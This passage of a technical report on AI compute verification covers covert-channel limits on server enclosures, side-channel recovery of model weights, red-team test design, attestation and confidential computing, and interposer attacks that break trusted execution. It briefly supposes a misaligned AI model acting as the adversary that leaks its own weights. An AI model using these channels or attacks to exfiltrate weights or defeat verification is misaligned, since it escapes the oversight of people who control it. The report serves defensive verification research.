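$$C \le B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{a\,P_{\text{covert}}}{P_{\text{jamming}}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{covert}}$ is the strongest signal the attacker can send without detection, and *a* is the fraction of it that gets past the shielding. The formula assumes that the jamming reaches the receiver at full strength. That is reasonable for a receiver in the next rack that is behind a metal sheet but has a jammer pointed at it. It doesn't hold for a receiver outside the enclosure, because the walls weaken the jamming as much as the signal. The effects of shielding and jamming then don't multiply, and the limit depends on whichever works better.

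Power cables are the hardest route to block, because a filter that lets the supply current through also passes slow signals. MIRI calculates that such a filter could let through 66 kb/s per cable, or 4.3 Mb/s over the 64 cables of one group of racks. It expects added noise to cut this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the cables would together carry 3.2 kb/s, more than half of a 5 kb/s allowance.

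The allowed leakage also adds up across a large site. If 100 enclosures each leaked 5 kb/s, together they could send the 70 billion weights in 13 days, so the facility's outer boundary would have to block the signals that escape the enclosures.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between 35,000 and 150,000 dollars per group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate is for machines that run models, and it leaves out guards and inspections. For a cluster that trains models, converting all the optical signals at the boundary to electrical ones and back, which removes anything hidden in the light, could add several percent.

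Inspections could cost far more than the parts. If a fraction *p* of the racks contain hidden hardware and an inspection always finds it, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Destructively taking apart ten racks would cost about 40 million dollars. It would have a 65% chance of catching a prover who had altered 10% of the racks, but only a 10% chance if the prover had altered 1%. A 95% chance in the 1% case would require taking apart 299 racks, worth about 1.2 billion dollars. X-rays and visual checks cost much less, and inspectors could limit destruction to the cheaper components where hardware is easiest to hide. MIRI is unsure whether even a full teardown would favour the inspector or the attacker.

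### Why a cheater who must stay hidden is easier to stop

In ordinary computer security, the attacker can keep trying, and the defender loses after one failure. MIRI argues that an arms-control agreement reverses this. A government that secretly breaks the agreement loses if the verifier catches it once, so the verifier can keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

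Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. This is how *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) summarises an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. If the loss is ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. Three independent sensors that each have a 20% chance of noticing a signal have a 49% chance of noticing it together. The verifier can also keep the sensitivity of its sensors secret, so the cheater has to plan for sensors that may be better than the real ones.

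This argument is good for long-running violations, which give the verifier many chances to detect them, but weaker for theft. A thief who has already sent out an adapter or a key keeps it after being caught, and an outside thief may not care about being caught.

The evidence for the proposal as a whole is thin. Naci Cankaya based it on three weeks of reading published research, and nobody had built a prototype. The physics behind the individual defences is well established, but the claim that they can limit leakage from a working AI cluster to a few kilobits per second is an informed expectation. Cankaya says governments would probably want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design.

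### Objections and replies

Cankaya later made these defences part of a larger verification system, and readers of that draft raised several objections, including one about false alarms. Because a data center is full of electronics, a sensor will sometimes react to an innocent fault. One reader argued that a cheater could stay within the range of ordinary false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya had already acknowledged that an anomaly doesn't reveal its cause, and that treating every fault as a violation would destroy the agreement. The draft proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on steps for investigating the rest. It doesn't resolve the objection, because it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the steps.

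A state could also build a copy of the defences and practise against it in secret. Cankaya concedes this but replies that the attacker would still have to beat every layer at once, on every attempt. That reply depends on the layers being independent. The 49% in the example above assumes that the sensors fail separately, but an attacker who practised would learn which signals all of them miss.

Some Trojans may be impossible to find by inspection. Cankaya cites one that changes only the chemical treatment of existing transistors and adds no circuits. The proposal handles this problem well, because a Trojan still has to transmit its data. Inspectors can find antennas and ultrasonic transmitters much more easily than altered transistors, and the limit on transmission capacity applies even if they never find the Trojan.

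Another reader pointed out that the AI model itself might be the adversary, while the draft considers only human ones. Shielding and filters would slow a model's transmissions as much as anyone else's. But the argument for tolerating imperfect detection relies on deterring governments that fear the consequences of being caught. A misaligned model might not care about those consequences, in which case the argument would no longer apply.

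The least settled question is how much harm a covert channel of a few kilobits per second could do. MIRI calls such a channel borderline useless for running a model in secret. But a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 5 kb/s could carry nearly 300 tokens per second, or 25 million a day. That is a tiny fraction of what a large cluster can produce and far too little for a secret commercial service, but plenty for a military plan or the source code of a cyberweapon. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as future work a more rigorous account of which secret workloads remain possible at a given covert bandwidth.

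## What a red team would have to show

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. Both sides of the dispute over weight leakage accept that an attacker can recover some weights from some chips. They disagree about whether an attacker could feasibly steal a whole trained model from a data center this way, and no experiment so far has come close enough to that to settle the question.

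### A ladder of claims

The statement that side channels leak weights can mean at least six things, each harder to show than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the signal depends on the weights, so changing a weight changes the trace. A stronger claim is that someone who already knows a weight can confirm from the traces that the chip is using it. That might be enough for an inspector checking a declared model, but it is no use to a thief. To recover an unknown weight, the attacker must pick the right value from thousands of candidates. To recover a layer, they must do this hundreds or thousands of times, with each guess relying on earlier ones, and to recover a working model, they must do it for every layer. The strongest claim is that all this works on a data center accelerator under normal load, with many customers' requests running together.

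| Claim | Best published evidence | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|
| The signal depends on the weights | Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*: one weight of a language model on an RTX 4090 | All inputs in a batch were identical |
| An attacker can confirm a known weight | Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA*: a few weights on a Jetson board | The testers had set all the weights |
| An attacker can recover an unknown weight | Fillo and colleagues: one weight on a microcontroller | Practice and attack used the same board |
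| An attacker can recover a whole layer | Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*: 288 weights on a Jetson board | The attackers chose the inputs |
| An attacker can recover a trained model that works | Batina and colleagues; Coqueret and colleagues: small networks on microcontrollers | Slow chips that do one operation at a time |
| The same on a data center accelerator under normal load | None | – |

The experiments with the simplest hardware recovered the most information. Qaiss and colleagues know of no earlier attack that recovered every layer of a realistically deep and complex trained network from an edge device, such as a smart camera or a drone.

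Their own simulation is not in the table because it involved no physical signal. It is more useful for ruling attacks out, since if correlation power analysis fails with perfect readings, it will also fail with noisy versions of the same readings.

The main disagreement is whether deep layers need many more traces than early ones. A red team could test this without stealing a whole model. The team could run a trained network on a Jetson board, give the attacker the true values of all the earlier weights, and ask the attacker to recover a few weights from a late layer. If the attack failed with this help, an attacker relying on their own guesses for those earlier weights would have no better chance with the same method and number of traces. If it succeeded, the team could repeat the test without the help.

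### The standard first test

Testers usually check whether a signal depends on a secret before they try to recover the secret. The standard method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed it for chips that perform encryption in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (2011). They wanted a test that a laboratory could finish in hours, without experts in every known attack.

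In the usual form of the test, the tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. A difference between the groups shows that the signal depends on the input, but doesn't show that it depends on the weights. To test for weight leakage, the tester keeps the input fixed and compares traces recorded with a fixed value of one weight to traces with random values of that weight. Both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* include this version of the test.

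For each moment in the trace, the tester calculates

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average signals in the two groups, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of traces. The denominator is the typical size of a difference that would arise by chance. By convention, a *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, put the chance of crossing this threshold at a given moment without any leak at about 0.00001.

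Suppose the two averages differ by 0.02 standard deviations, and each group has *n* traces. Then

$$t = \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{2/n}} = 4.5 \quad\text{when}\quad n = 2\left(\frac{4.5}{0.02}\right)^2 = 101{,}250$$

so the tester needs about 101,000 traces per group. Even then, random variation will push *t* below 4.5 about half the time, and the test will miss the leak. Whitnall and Oswald advise deciding in advance how small a leak the test should detect and how reliably. Detecting this one 90% of the time takes about 167,000 traces per group.

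False alarms are also a problem, because the tester repeats the calculation at every point in a long trace. The *BarraCUDA* traces from the older Jetson board had 400,000 points each. With a false-alarm probability of 0.00001 per point, about four points would cross the threshold even if the chip leaked nothing. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require a second, independent set of traces, and a device fails only if *t* crosses the threshold at the same point and in the same direction in both sets. With 400,000 points, the chance that a chip with no leakage fails is about 1 in 50,000.

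They also recommend alternating between the two groups during recording. If the tester records one group in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in temperature can look like a leak. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues had to start a new software session on the GPU whenever they changed a weight. The group with the fixed weight didn't need these restarts, so the restarts themselves could have altered the signal. To guard against false positives, they checked that the signal for a few weights also correlated with the values the leakage model predicted.

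### Why the score does not measure what a thief can take

The *t* score depends on how many measurements the tester takes as well as on the size of the leak. The table shows the average *t* for a fixed difference of 0.02 standard deviations as the number of measurements changes.

| Traces per group | Average *t* |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 101,250 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 14 |
| 10 million | 45 |

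A chip with this leak would usually pass a test that uses 10,000 traces and fail one that uses a million. The international standard ISO 17825 sets the sample size at 10,000 traces for its security level 3, so a certified device could have such a leak. The *BarraCUDA* attack used up to 20 million traces.

A pass can also mislead because the basic test examines each moment separately. The attack in *Kraken* combined the signal from several moments, and Whitnall and Oswald point out that such combinations can contain information even when no single moment shows a difference in averages. They conclude that a test can find evidence of a leak but cannot prove that there is none.

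A device that fails Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) doesn't necessarily leak enough for an attacker to steal the weights. The tester sets the weight and controls everything else, while an attacker has to predict the signal for each possible value. On the RTX 4090, the test detected the influence of a single weight. But to recover that weight, an attacker who didn't know the neighbouring weights would have to search about 22 trillion combinations and hold the other inputs fixed. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) calls TVLA a qualitative tool and warns against treating it as a pass-fail test of whether a device is safe.

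The rank of the correct value is more informative about theft. In the *Kraken* language model test, each weight had 5,106 candidate values, so identifying the correct one with no other information takes about 12.3 bits. For the weight whose true value ranked twelfth, an attacker who shortlisted the top twelve candidates would still need 3.6 bits to choose between them, so the traces supplied about 8.7 bits. This figure assumes that the seven neighbours are already known, and anyone who quotes it should state that assumption.

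### What a sound report contains

A red team's report should state how close the attacker got to the hardware, whether they chose the inputs, and which features of the target made the attack easier. In the experiment by Fillo and colleagues, the board signalled the start of each run, so the attacker knew where in the trace to look. The program also did floating-point multiplication in software, which spreads it over many simple instructions, even though the chip had a hardware unit for it. These conditions don't make the result wrong, but a thief attacking a commercial product may have neither advantage.

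**Trained weights.** To test whether someone can steal a useful model, a red team has to use trained weights. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, random weights behaved differently from trained ones, especially in deep layers.

A red team would have to recover weights it does not already know. Fillo and colleagues rightly used the true weight only to check the result, not to guide the search, but they had chosen that weight themselves. Instead, one group could load a model and keep its weights secret while another attacks it and commits to its guesses before seeing the answers. The attackers would also have to build on their own earlier guesses, including the wrong ones. Otherwise, they could recover many weights individually without discovering that their errors would have ruined the recovery of the next layer.

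As a control, the attackers should run the same analysis on traces from a different model, or pair the right traces with the wrong inputs. If the "correct" weight still ranks first, something other than leakage produced the result. Claims about a working copy need another control, because attackers often repair a copy with extra training. Comparing the copy with a model that received the same training but no information from the traces shows how much of the copy's accuracy came from the leak.

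**Traces and hours.** A red team should report the time spent on recording, alignment and analysis separately, because they scale differently. The attacker can reuse one set of recordings for many weights, but has to repeat the analysis for each. In *BarraCUDA*, aligning the traces from the older Jetson board took a day or two. Published numbers vary for what should be the same experiment. Horvath and colleagues give 20 million traces as the most they needed, while the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues says Horvath's team recorded about 15 million. Publishing the traces would let others check these figures.

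A red team should report the share of all targeted weights that it recovered exactly and the typical size of the errors. The number of traces that *BarraCUDA* needed varied considerably from weight to weight, so a graph of one successful recovery can make an attack look more reliable than it is. For a whole model, the red team should also report the copy's accuracy and how often its answers agree with the original's.

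A red team should report the leak rate in **bits per second**, so that side channels can be compared with the covert channels in the previous section. *BarraCUDA* recovered 9,564 parameters of 16 bits each, or about 153,000 bits, from ten days of recording, which is 0.18 bits per second. A covert channel limited to 5 kilobits per second would be about 28,000 times as fast. This comparison may understate the side channel's rate, since the same recordings might have yielded more weights with further analysis. The red team should therefore also report recording time and computing time separately.

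### Equipment, funding and disclosure

Most academic groups have tested small boards or consumer graphics cards. Shared equipment could help produce the missing results on data center hardware. MATS lists an experimental platform called Side Channel Cloud among the resources for fellows working with Gabriel Kulp. In an earlier MATS project on a data center GPU, researchers could read the sensors from the same programming notebook that ran the model, so they could easily match each part of the signal to the code that produced it.

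Giving the attackers the exact timing of every operation is ideal for finding out whether a signal depends on the weights, but it would overstate what a thief can do, because a thief doesn't get that information. A fair test on shared equipment would hide it from the attackers during the final attempt. The test would also add other users' requests, since the strongest claim on the ladder is about a machine under normal load. The past projects that MATS lists concern expert routing, logging and workload identification, and none set out to recover weights.

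Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has offered $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware mechanisms that could protect weights or help verify agreements on AI. The call covers attacks on existing protections, such as secure memory and trusted execution environments, and on new ones, such as devices that limit how fast data can leave a server. Applicants can attack the mechanisms or run competitions in which some teams build protections and others try to break them. Longview wants the results to convince non-technical observers as well, whether the attackers succeed or fail.

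The call does not single out the theft of weights through side channels. A proposal on this topic would fit best as a test of an enclosure or another protection. Competitions suit the problem well because the organisers can keep the weights secret, give every team the same traces and compare the results directly.

A red team should tell the vendor before it publishes. Software fixes can take weeks, but a chip's emissions depend largely on its design, and changing that may have to wait for the next generation. Longview Philanthropy says it is particularly interested in flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture. After *BarraCUDA*, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access, which is little help to a company that sells the device to the attacker. The vendor can address some leaks in software. For example, compiled libraries determine the order in which a GPU adds up products, so a library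 update could make the running total harder to predict without changing the chip. To assess such a fix, the vendor needs a report with enough detail to repeat the measurement.

### Testing a defence

Masking splits each secret number into random parts. Suppose the weight is 3 and the chip counts from 0 to 255 before starting again at 0. On one run, the chip could store the weight as 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping around. On the next run it could use 17 and 242. To multiply by an input of 2, the chip doubles each part, and the results add up to 518, which wraps around to 6. The chip never handles the number 3, and each part on its own is equally likely to be any value. An attacker has to combine the signals from both parts, which usually takes many more traces.

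Multiplication and addition are easy to do this way, but functions such as ReLU depend on the sign of the whole number, so the chip needs special circuits or instructions to find the sign without putting the parts together. Another defence, dual-rail logic, requires a different chip. It pairs every wire with a second that carries the opposite value, so the same number of wires switch whatever the data.

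In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) looked for a defence that works on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator already on sale for devices such as cameras. The chip doesn't support the operations that masking needs, and shuffling assumes that multiplications happen one after another. They instead trained several versions of each layer and switched between them at random. The versions do the same job with different weights, and the training increases the differences between them while keeping the model accurate with any combination.

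They tested this with TVLA, comparing fixed and random inputs. For a small digit-reading network with two versions of each layer, the peak *t* fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. Using eight copies of each layer, more strongly separated, brought most of the second layer's signal below 4.5, with a peak slightly above it. The first layer's peak was still 42.

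These scores are not directly comparable because the first experiment used 100,000 traces and the second used 20,000. Converting them to standard deviations removes the effect of the number of traces, assuming both groups are equally noisy.

| Model | Peak *t*, second layer | Total traces | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 312 | 100,000 | 1.97 |
| Two versions | 101 | 100,000 | 0.64 |
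| Eight versions, strongly separated | About 4.5 | 20,000 | 0.06 |

The improvement is large. The number of traces needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so two versions raise that number about tenfold and eight versions about a thousandfold. But with 100,000 traces, the protected second layer would probably have scored about 10 and clearly failed.

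The protection makes models much slower. With two versions, the digit reader took 3.4 times as long to run and 2.3 times as much space. With eight less strongly separated versions, it took 5.1 times as long to run, and each round of training took 30 times as long. In a version of EfficientNet, Kurian and colleagues protected only the first two layers, which *BarraCUDA* had attacked. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1% and the model grew by 4%, but it ran 3.2 times slower. The peak score fell by 71% in one layer and 49% in the other.

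It is less clear how much harder the weights are to steal. A test that varies the inputs can't separate leakage about the inputs from leakage about the weights. Kurian and colleagues attribute the remaining signal in the first layer to the inputs, and comparing fixed and random weights could check this. An attacker also needs only one version of each layer, because any combination of versions works. If the attacker could tell from a trace which version was running, they could group the traces by version and attack each group separately, which would remove much of the protection. In convolutional layers, the chip calculates every version on every run, in random order, and keeps one result, so all the weights still produce a signal each time.

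The most informative test would be to repeat the *BarraCUDA* attack on a protected and an unprotected model and compare how many traces are needed to recover the same weights. The attackers should know how the defence works and be free to adapt to it.

### Which attackers a result speaks to

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels. Each describes a system that can probably stop attackers with a given amount of skill, time and money.

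| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days, 1,000 dollars |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks, 10,000 dollars |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, 1 million dollars |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, 10 million dollars |
| SL5 | A top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, 1 billion dollars |

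A successful attack rules out every security level that is meant to stop attackers capable of the same attack. If ten researchers with only a technician's access recovered a working model from a data center GPU in a few months, the system would not meet SL3 or anything above it. A failed attack is evidence only about attackers with similar resources. If the same researchers failed after months of trying, that would be little evidence that the system could resist an agency with a hundred times as many people and its own specialised equipment.

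The earlier estimate of $33 million to analyse a model with 70 billion weights exceeds the SL4 budget but is about 3% of the SL5 budget. The estimate of $2 billion, which assumes a more realistic number of traces, exceeds even the SL5 budget, although better methods could lower it.

The later SL5 standard sets specific requirements for the top security level. An SL5 attacker may tamper with equipment before delivery or leave a sensor in place for years, so a red team that only tests with an antenna outside the server room can't show that a system meets the standard.

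The number of traces in a defence test should also match the number an attacker could collect. Goodwill and colleagues let a laboratory use fewer traces if the device limits how many an attacker can record with the same key. A company can change an encryption key often, but a deployed model may use the same weights for months. At the speed of the *BarraCUDA* recordings, an attacker would need less than 15 minutes to collect the 20,000 traces used to test the strongest Edge TPU defence. In a year, the time RAND allows an SL4 attacker, they could collect 730 million, enough to detect a difference of about 0.0003 standard deviations.

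## Verifying the workload by trusting the chip

An accelerator handles all the code, weights and data that a verifier wants to know about. Baker and colleagues point out that an instrument outside the chip can only infer these from indirect measurements, which leaves room for error and cheating. Letting the chip report on its own work would avoid this. The approach builds on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it. Chipmakers already sell this feature, mostly to reassure cloud customers about the machines they rent.

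### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to sign.

The process begins in the factory, where the manufacturer fuses keys into Nvidia's H100 GPU, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The manufacturer also vouches for the matching public key, so a verifier can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

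When the chip starts up, it loads its software in stages. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip combines the hashes into a single running measurement:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(s_i))$$

Here $s_i$ is the software loaded in stage *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ∥ means writing one number after the other.

A toy version shows how this exposes a change. Each update multiplies the old measurement by 31, adds the hash of the new software, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If two pieces of software have the hashes 12 and 45, the measurement goes from 0 to 12 to 29. If someone alters the first piece so that its hash becomes 13, the measurement ends at 60, even though the second piece is unchanged. Real measurements have hundreds of bits, so nobody can feasibly find malicious software that gives the same result.

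Many chips also have secure boot, which stops system software from loading unless it has an approved signature, usually the vendor's. Secure boot is separate from the measurement, which records the software that loaded.

The verifier now sends the chip a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with its final measurement *m*, using its private key *k*:

$$\text{report} = \big(n,\; m,\; \mathrm{Sign}_k(n, m)\big)$$

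The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the value that approved software should give. Without the nonce, a prover could save a good report, load different software and send the old report again.

Nvidia offers these checks through a service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the server collects measurements signed by the GPU and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia compares them with reference values that it creates along with each firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. A verifier who relies on this service is trusting Nvidia for the keys, the reference values and the comparison.

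### What Nvidia's confidential computing adds

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the data. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the work inside a trusted execution environment. The documentation for Intel's attestation service describes a GPU's protection as an extension of a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor, the CPU. The CPU's environment checks the GPU's report before sending it data, so the arrangement is only as secure as the CPU.

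Intel's older CPU technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, also CPU technologies, each protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. Ansari considers TDX more relevant than SGX to AI governance because TDX could in principle isolate an entire training job.

Confidential computing could let a verifier test a secret model without seeing it. Baker and colleagues describe how both sides would encrypt their data and release it only to an agreed program on specific hardware. The prover can read the program beforehand and limit its output to pass or fail. Each test then reveals only one bit, so the verifier can't extract much of a large model. The hardware then signs the result, which assures the verifier that the agreed program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with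 Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology.

Ansari sees scale as the main limitation, because confidential computing on GPUs did not support workloads spread across several GPUs. That claim is at least partly out of date, since Intel lists multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the newer B200. But attesting a handful of GPUs in a server is much easier than attesting a training run across thousands.

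### What a report proves

A valid report proves that something with the chip's private key signed the measurement after the verifier sent the nonce. If the key has never left the chip, the verifier also knows that this chip loaded the measured software.

| Question | Does the report answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, if its key is still secret |
| What software did it load? | Yes, for the software included in the measurement |
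| Which inputs did it receive? | No |
| What did it compute afterwards? | No |
| Is the prover using other machines? | No |

A GPU could answer customers' questions in the morning and train an undeclared model in the afternoon. Its firmware would be the same, so its attestation report would pass both times. Measuring the application as well would detect some undeclared workloads but not all, because the same program can run many different models on any input.

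A daily check also leaves the chip unchecked for the rest of the day. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that approved firmware stays in place, such as a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without that firmware, or queries at unpredictable times. If a prover uses unapproved firmware 10% of the time and can't switch back before answering, 29 independent queries have a 95% chance of catching them. However, the queries need a connection to the data center, which may conflict with isolating it from outside networks for security.

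### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose verifying the workload itself by having chips sign certificates of what they run. Secure boot would ensure that every AI chip and CPU in a cluster always runs system software that produces these certificates.

When loading a job, the prover would declare whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software would then check the declaration against the code and data as the job runs. The output of a training job isn't necessarily the trained model, because a prover could hide other weights in output that looks harmless. But training has recognisable features. For example, the chips in a cluster regularly combine their results to keep their copies of the weights in step, so the numbers they exchange should fit the declared model.

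The chip would sign a certificate of the outcome. For training, the certificate would state that a particular model came from particular code and data, and for inference, that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular input. If the checks are too sensitive to run in front of the prover, the chip could sign a log instead, and the verifier could test it later under confidential computing or on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

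A prover could still hide a job by withholding its certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the prover can't change, and sign the count along with a nonce when the verifier asks. Alternatively, each certificate could record the job's computing time, and the verifier could compare the total with the chip-hours available. A cluster of 1,000 chips running continuously for 30 days provides 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 650,000, the missing 70,000 could have kept 97 chips busy for the whole 30 days. The verifier has to know how many chips there are and how much of the time they were running.

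The chips would also have to check one another, since an unapproved chip in the cluster could exchange data without logging it.

A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software, but the hardest part, recognising weights and data that a prover has deliberately disguised, is unsolved. The system software must also be free of serious flaws, and a general-purpose operating system such as Linux has millions of lines of code that could contain them. Using a small hypervisor may make this problem more manageable. Hypervisors are the programs that keep virtual machines apart, and some have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought that one of these would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

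Certificates don't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about. To address this, Baker and colleagues consider chips that stop working properly unless their owner complies. In one design that Ansari describes, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. This would make a hidden data center nearly useless, but whoever issues the licences could also use them to cripple another country's computers.

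### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

AI chips are complicated, and their makers compete on speed. A chip that runs a workload and also verifies it must therefore be both fast and extremely secure. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would separate the two jobs. Ansari describes the design as a second, smaller chip, called a guarantee processor, which shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and sits between it and the outside world.

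All instructions and data would pass through the guarantee processor. It could count operations, hash the training data, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and sign records of what happened. If someone broke into the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The records could support claims about how much computation went into a model, what data the prover trained it on and how they deployed it. They could also support negative claims, such as that the chip did no training in a given month, because the guarantee processor would have monitored everything that went in and out of the chip.

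To count computation correctly, the guarantee processors would have to keep track of which work they had already counted. Suppose two chips each do 10 units of training on the same model and then merge their results, so the merged model has 20 units of training behind it. If they merged again without further training and added their records of 20 units each, the total would wrongly rise to 40.

A small dedicated processor is easier to secure than a whole AI chip, and the proposal recommends building it from open-source security designs, such as OpenTitan, that anyone can inspect. But a single flaw in the processor would undermine the whole verification scheme. The processor might also slow the AI chip down, because traffic to and from AI chips can reach terabytes per second. Ansari notes that nobody has published how large the slowdown would be.

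An alternative design avoids the single point of failure by spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks could also protect their keys against power analysis and deliberate electrical glitches.

### How ready each proposal is

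In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" if the remaining work is engineering. It "requires R&D" if the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and it is "speculative" if there is no clear route to implementation.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
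| Remote attestation, building on commercial products | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation in a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |

Workload certificates have no entry. The closest entry is workload attestation. Certificates that a prover can't withhold would be at least as difficult as workload attestation, because they also need permanent secure boot.

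Even with a crash programme, these mechanisms would take years to have an effect. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, a built-in counter of a chip's total computation, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that timeline, if work started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, the handful of companies that now make advanced chips may have more competitors, which would make it harder to require new features in every chip.

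### The prover holds the hardware

The main objection is that the prover owns the machine. A private key is worthless as proof once the prover has extracted it, and they can spend as long as they like extracting it in their own building. Vendors designed their trusted execution environments mainly to resist malicious software, including software run by the machine's operator, and did not promise protection from an operator with physical access to the circuit board.

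In 2025 researchers published three attacks of this kind, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer, a device that sits on the connection between a processor and its memory chips.

The protected data on that connection are encrypted, but in the systems that WireTap and TEE.fail attacked, the same data at the same address always give the same encrypted value. If a memory location can hold only "yes" or "no", an observer who has seen the encrypted form of each can tell which one it holds without learning the encryption key. The researchers built a dictionary matching encrypted values to their contents and used it to work out secrets that the processor was using.

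| Attack | Systems | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | The secrecy of protected data, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | Both secrecy and integrity, by reading and changing protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Attestation on Intel systems, and the secrecy of signing keys on AMD's |

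The attacks were cheap. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. *TEE.fail*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) of their attack, reports that the device cost under 1,000 dollars, whereas earlier work had put the figure at about 170,000 dollars.

TEE.fail matters most for verification because it broke attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel still listed as fully trusted. With it, they could sign attestation reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work outside any trusted environment, by presenting a genuine report for a GPU in a different computer as their own.

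The weak points were the CPU, which attests to the GPU, and the lack of a link between the GPU's report and a particular machine. No key was extracted from an Nvidia GPU. Putting an interposer inside the sealed package that holds a GPU's main memory would probably be much harder.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to stop such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM unchanged. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to an additional encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. Software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM, and Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not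 update the memory encryption on existing CPUs.

The vendors' reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to keep its facilities physically secure. It doesn't help a verifier, because the company that controls the facility is the one under suspicion. Chuang and colleagues report that users defend themselves by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility or by accepting only particular CPUs known to be in one. These defences have the same problem, and work only if somebody other than the prover guards the facility.

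An operator may not need to open the machine. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that the operator's system still shares physical hardware with the virtual machine that TDX protects. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for confidential computing and related security functions.

Ansari replies that protection doesn't have to be perfect. To deter companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state could defeat the protection on individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of them is implausible. Inspectors could also look for signs of tampering, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

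That argument is convincing for attacks that alter chips one at a time, but stealing keys takes less effort. One stolen key can sign any number of false reports, so the effort no longer grows with the scale of the cheating. A verifier could fix this by keeping a register of chips and accepting only one machine per key, so that a prover with 1,000 machines would have to steal 1,000 keys. An interposer also leaves the processor intact, so inspectors would need seals or cameras around the whole server to have a good chance of finding evidence.

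### Would rival states trust the same chip?

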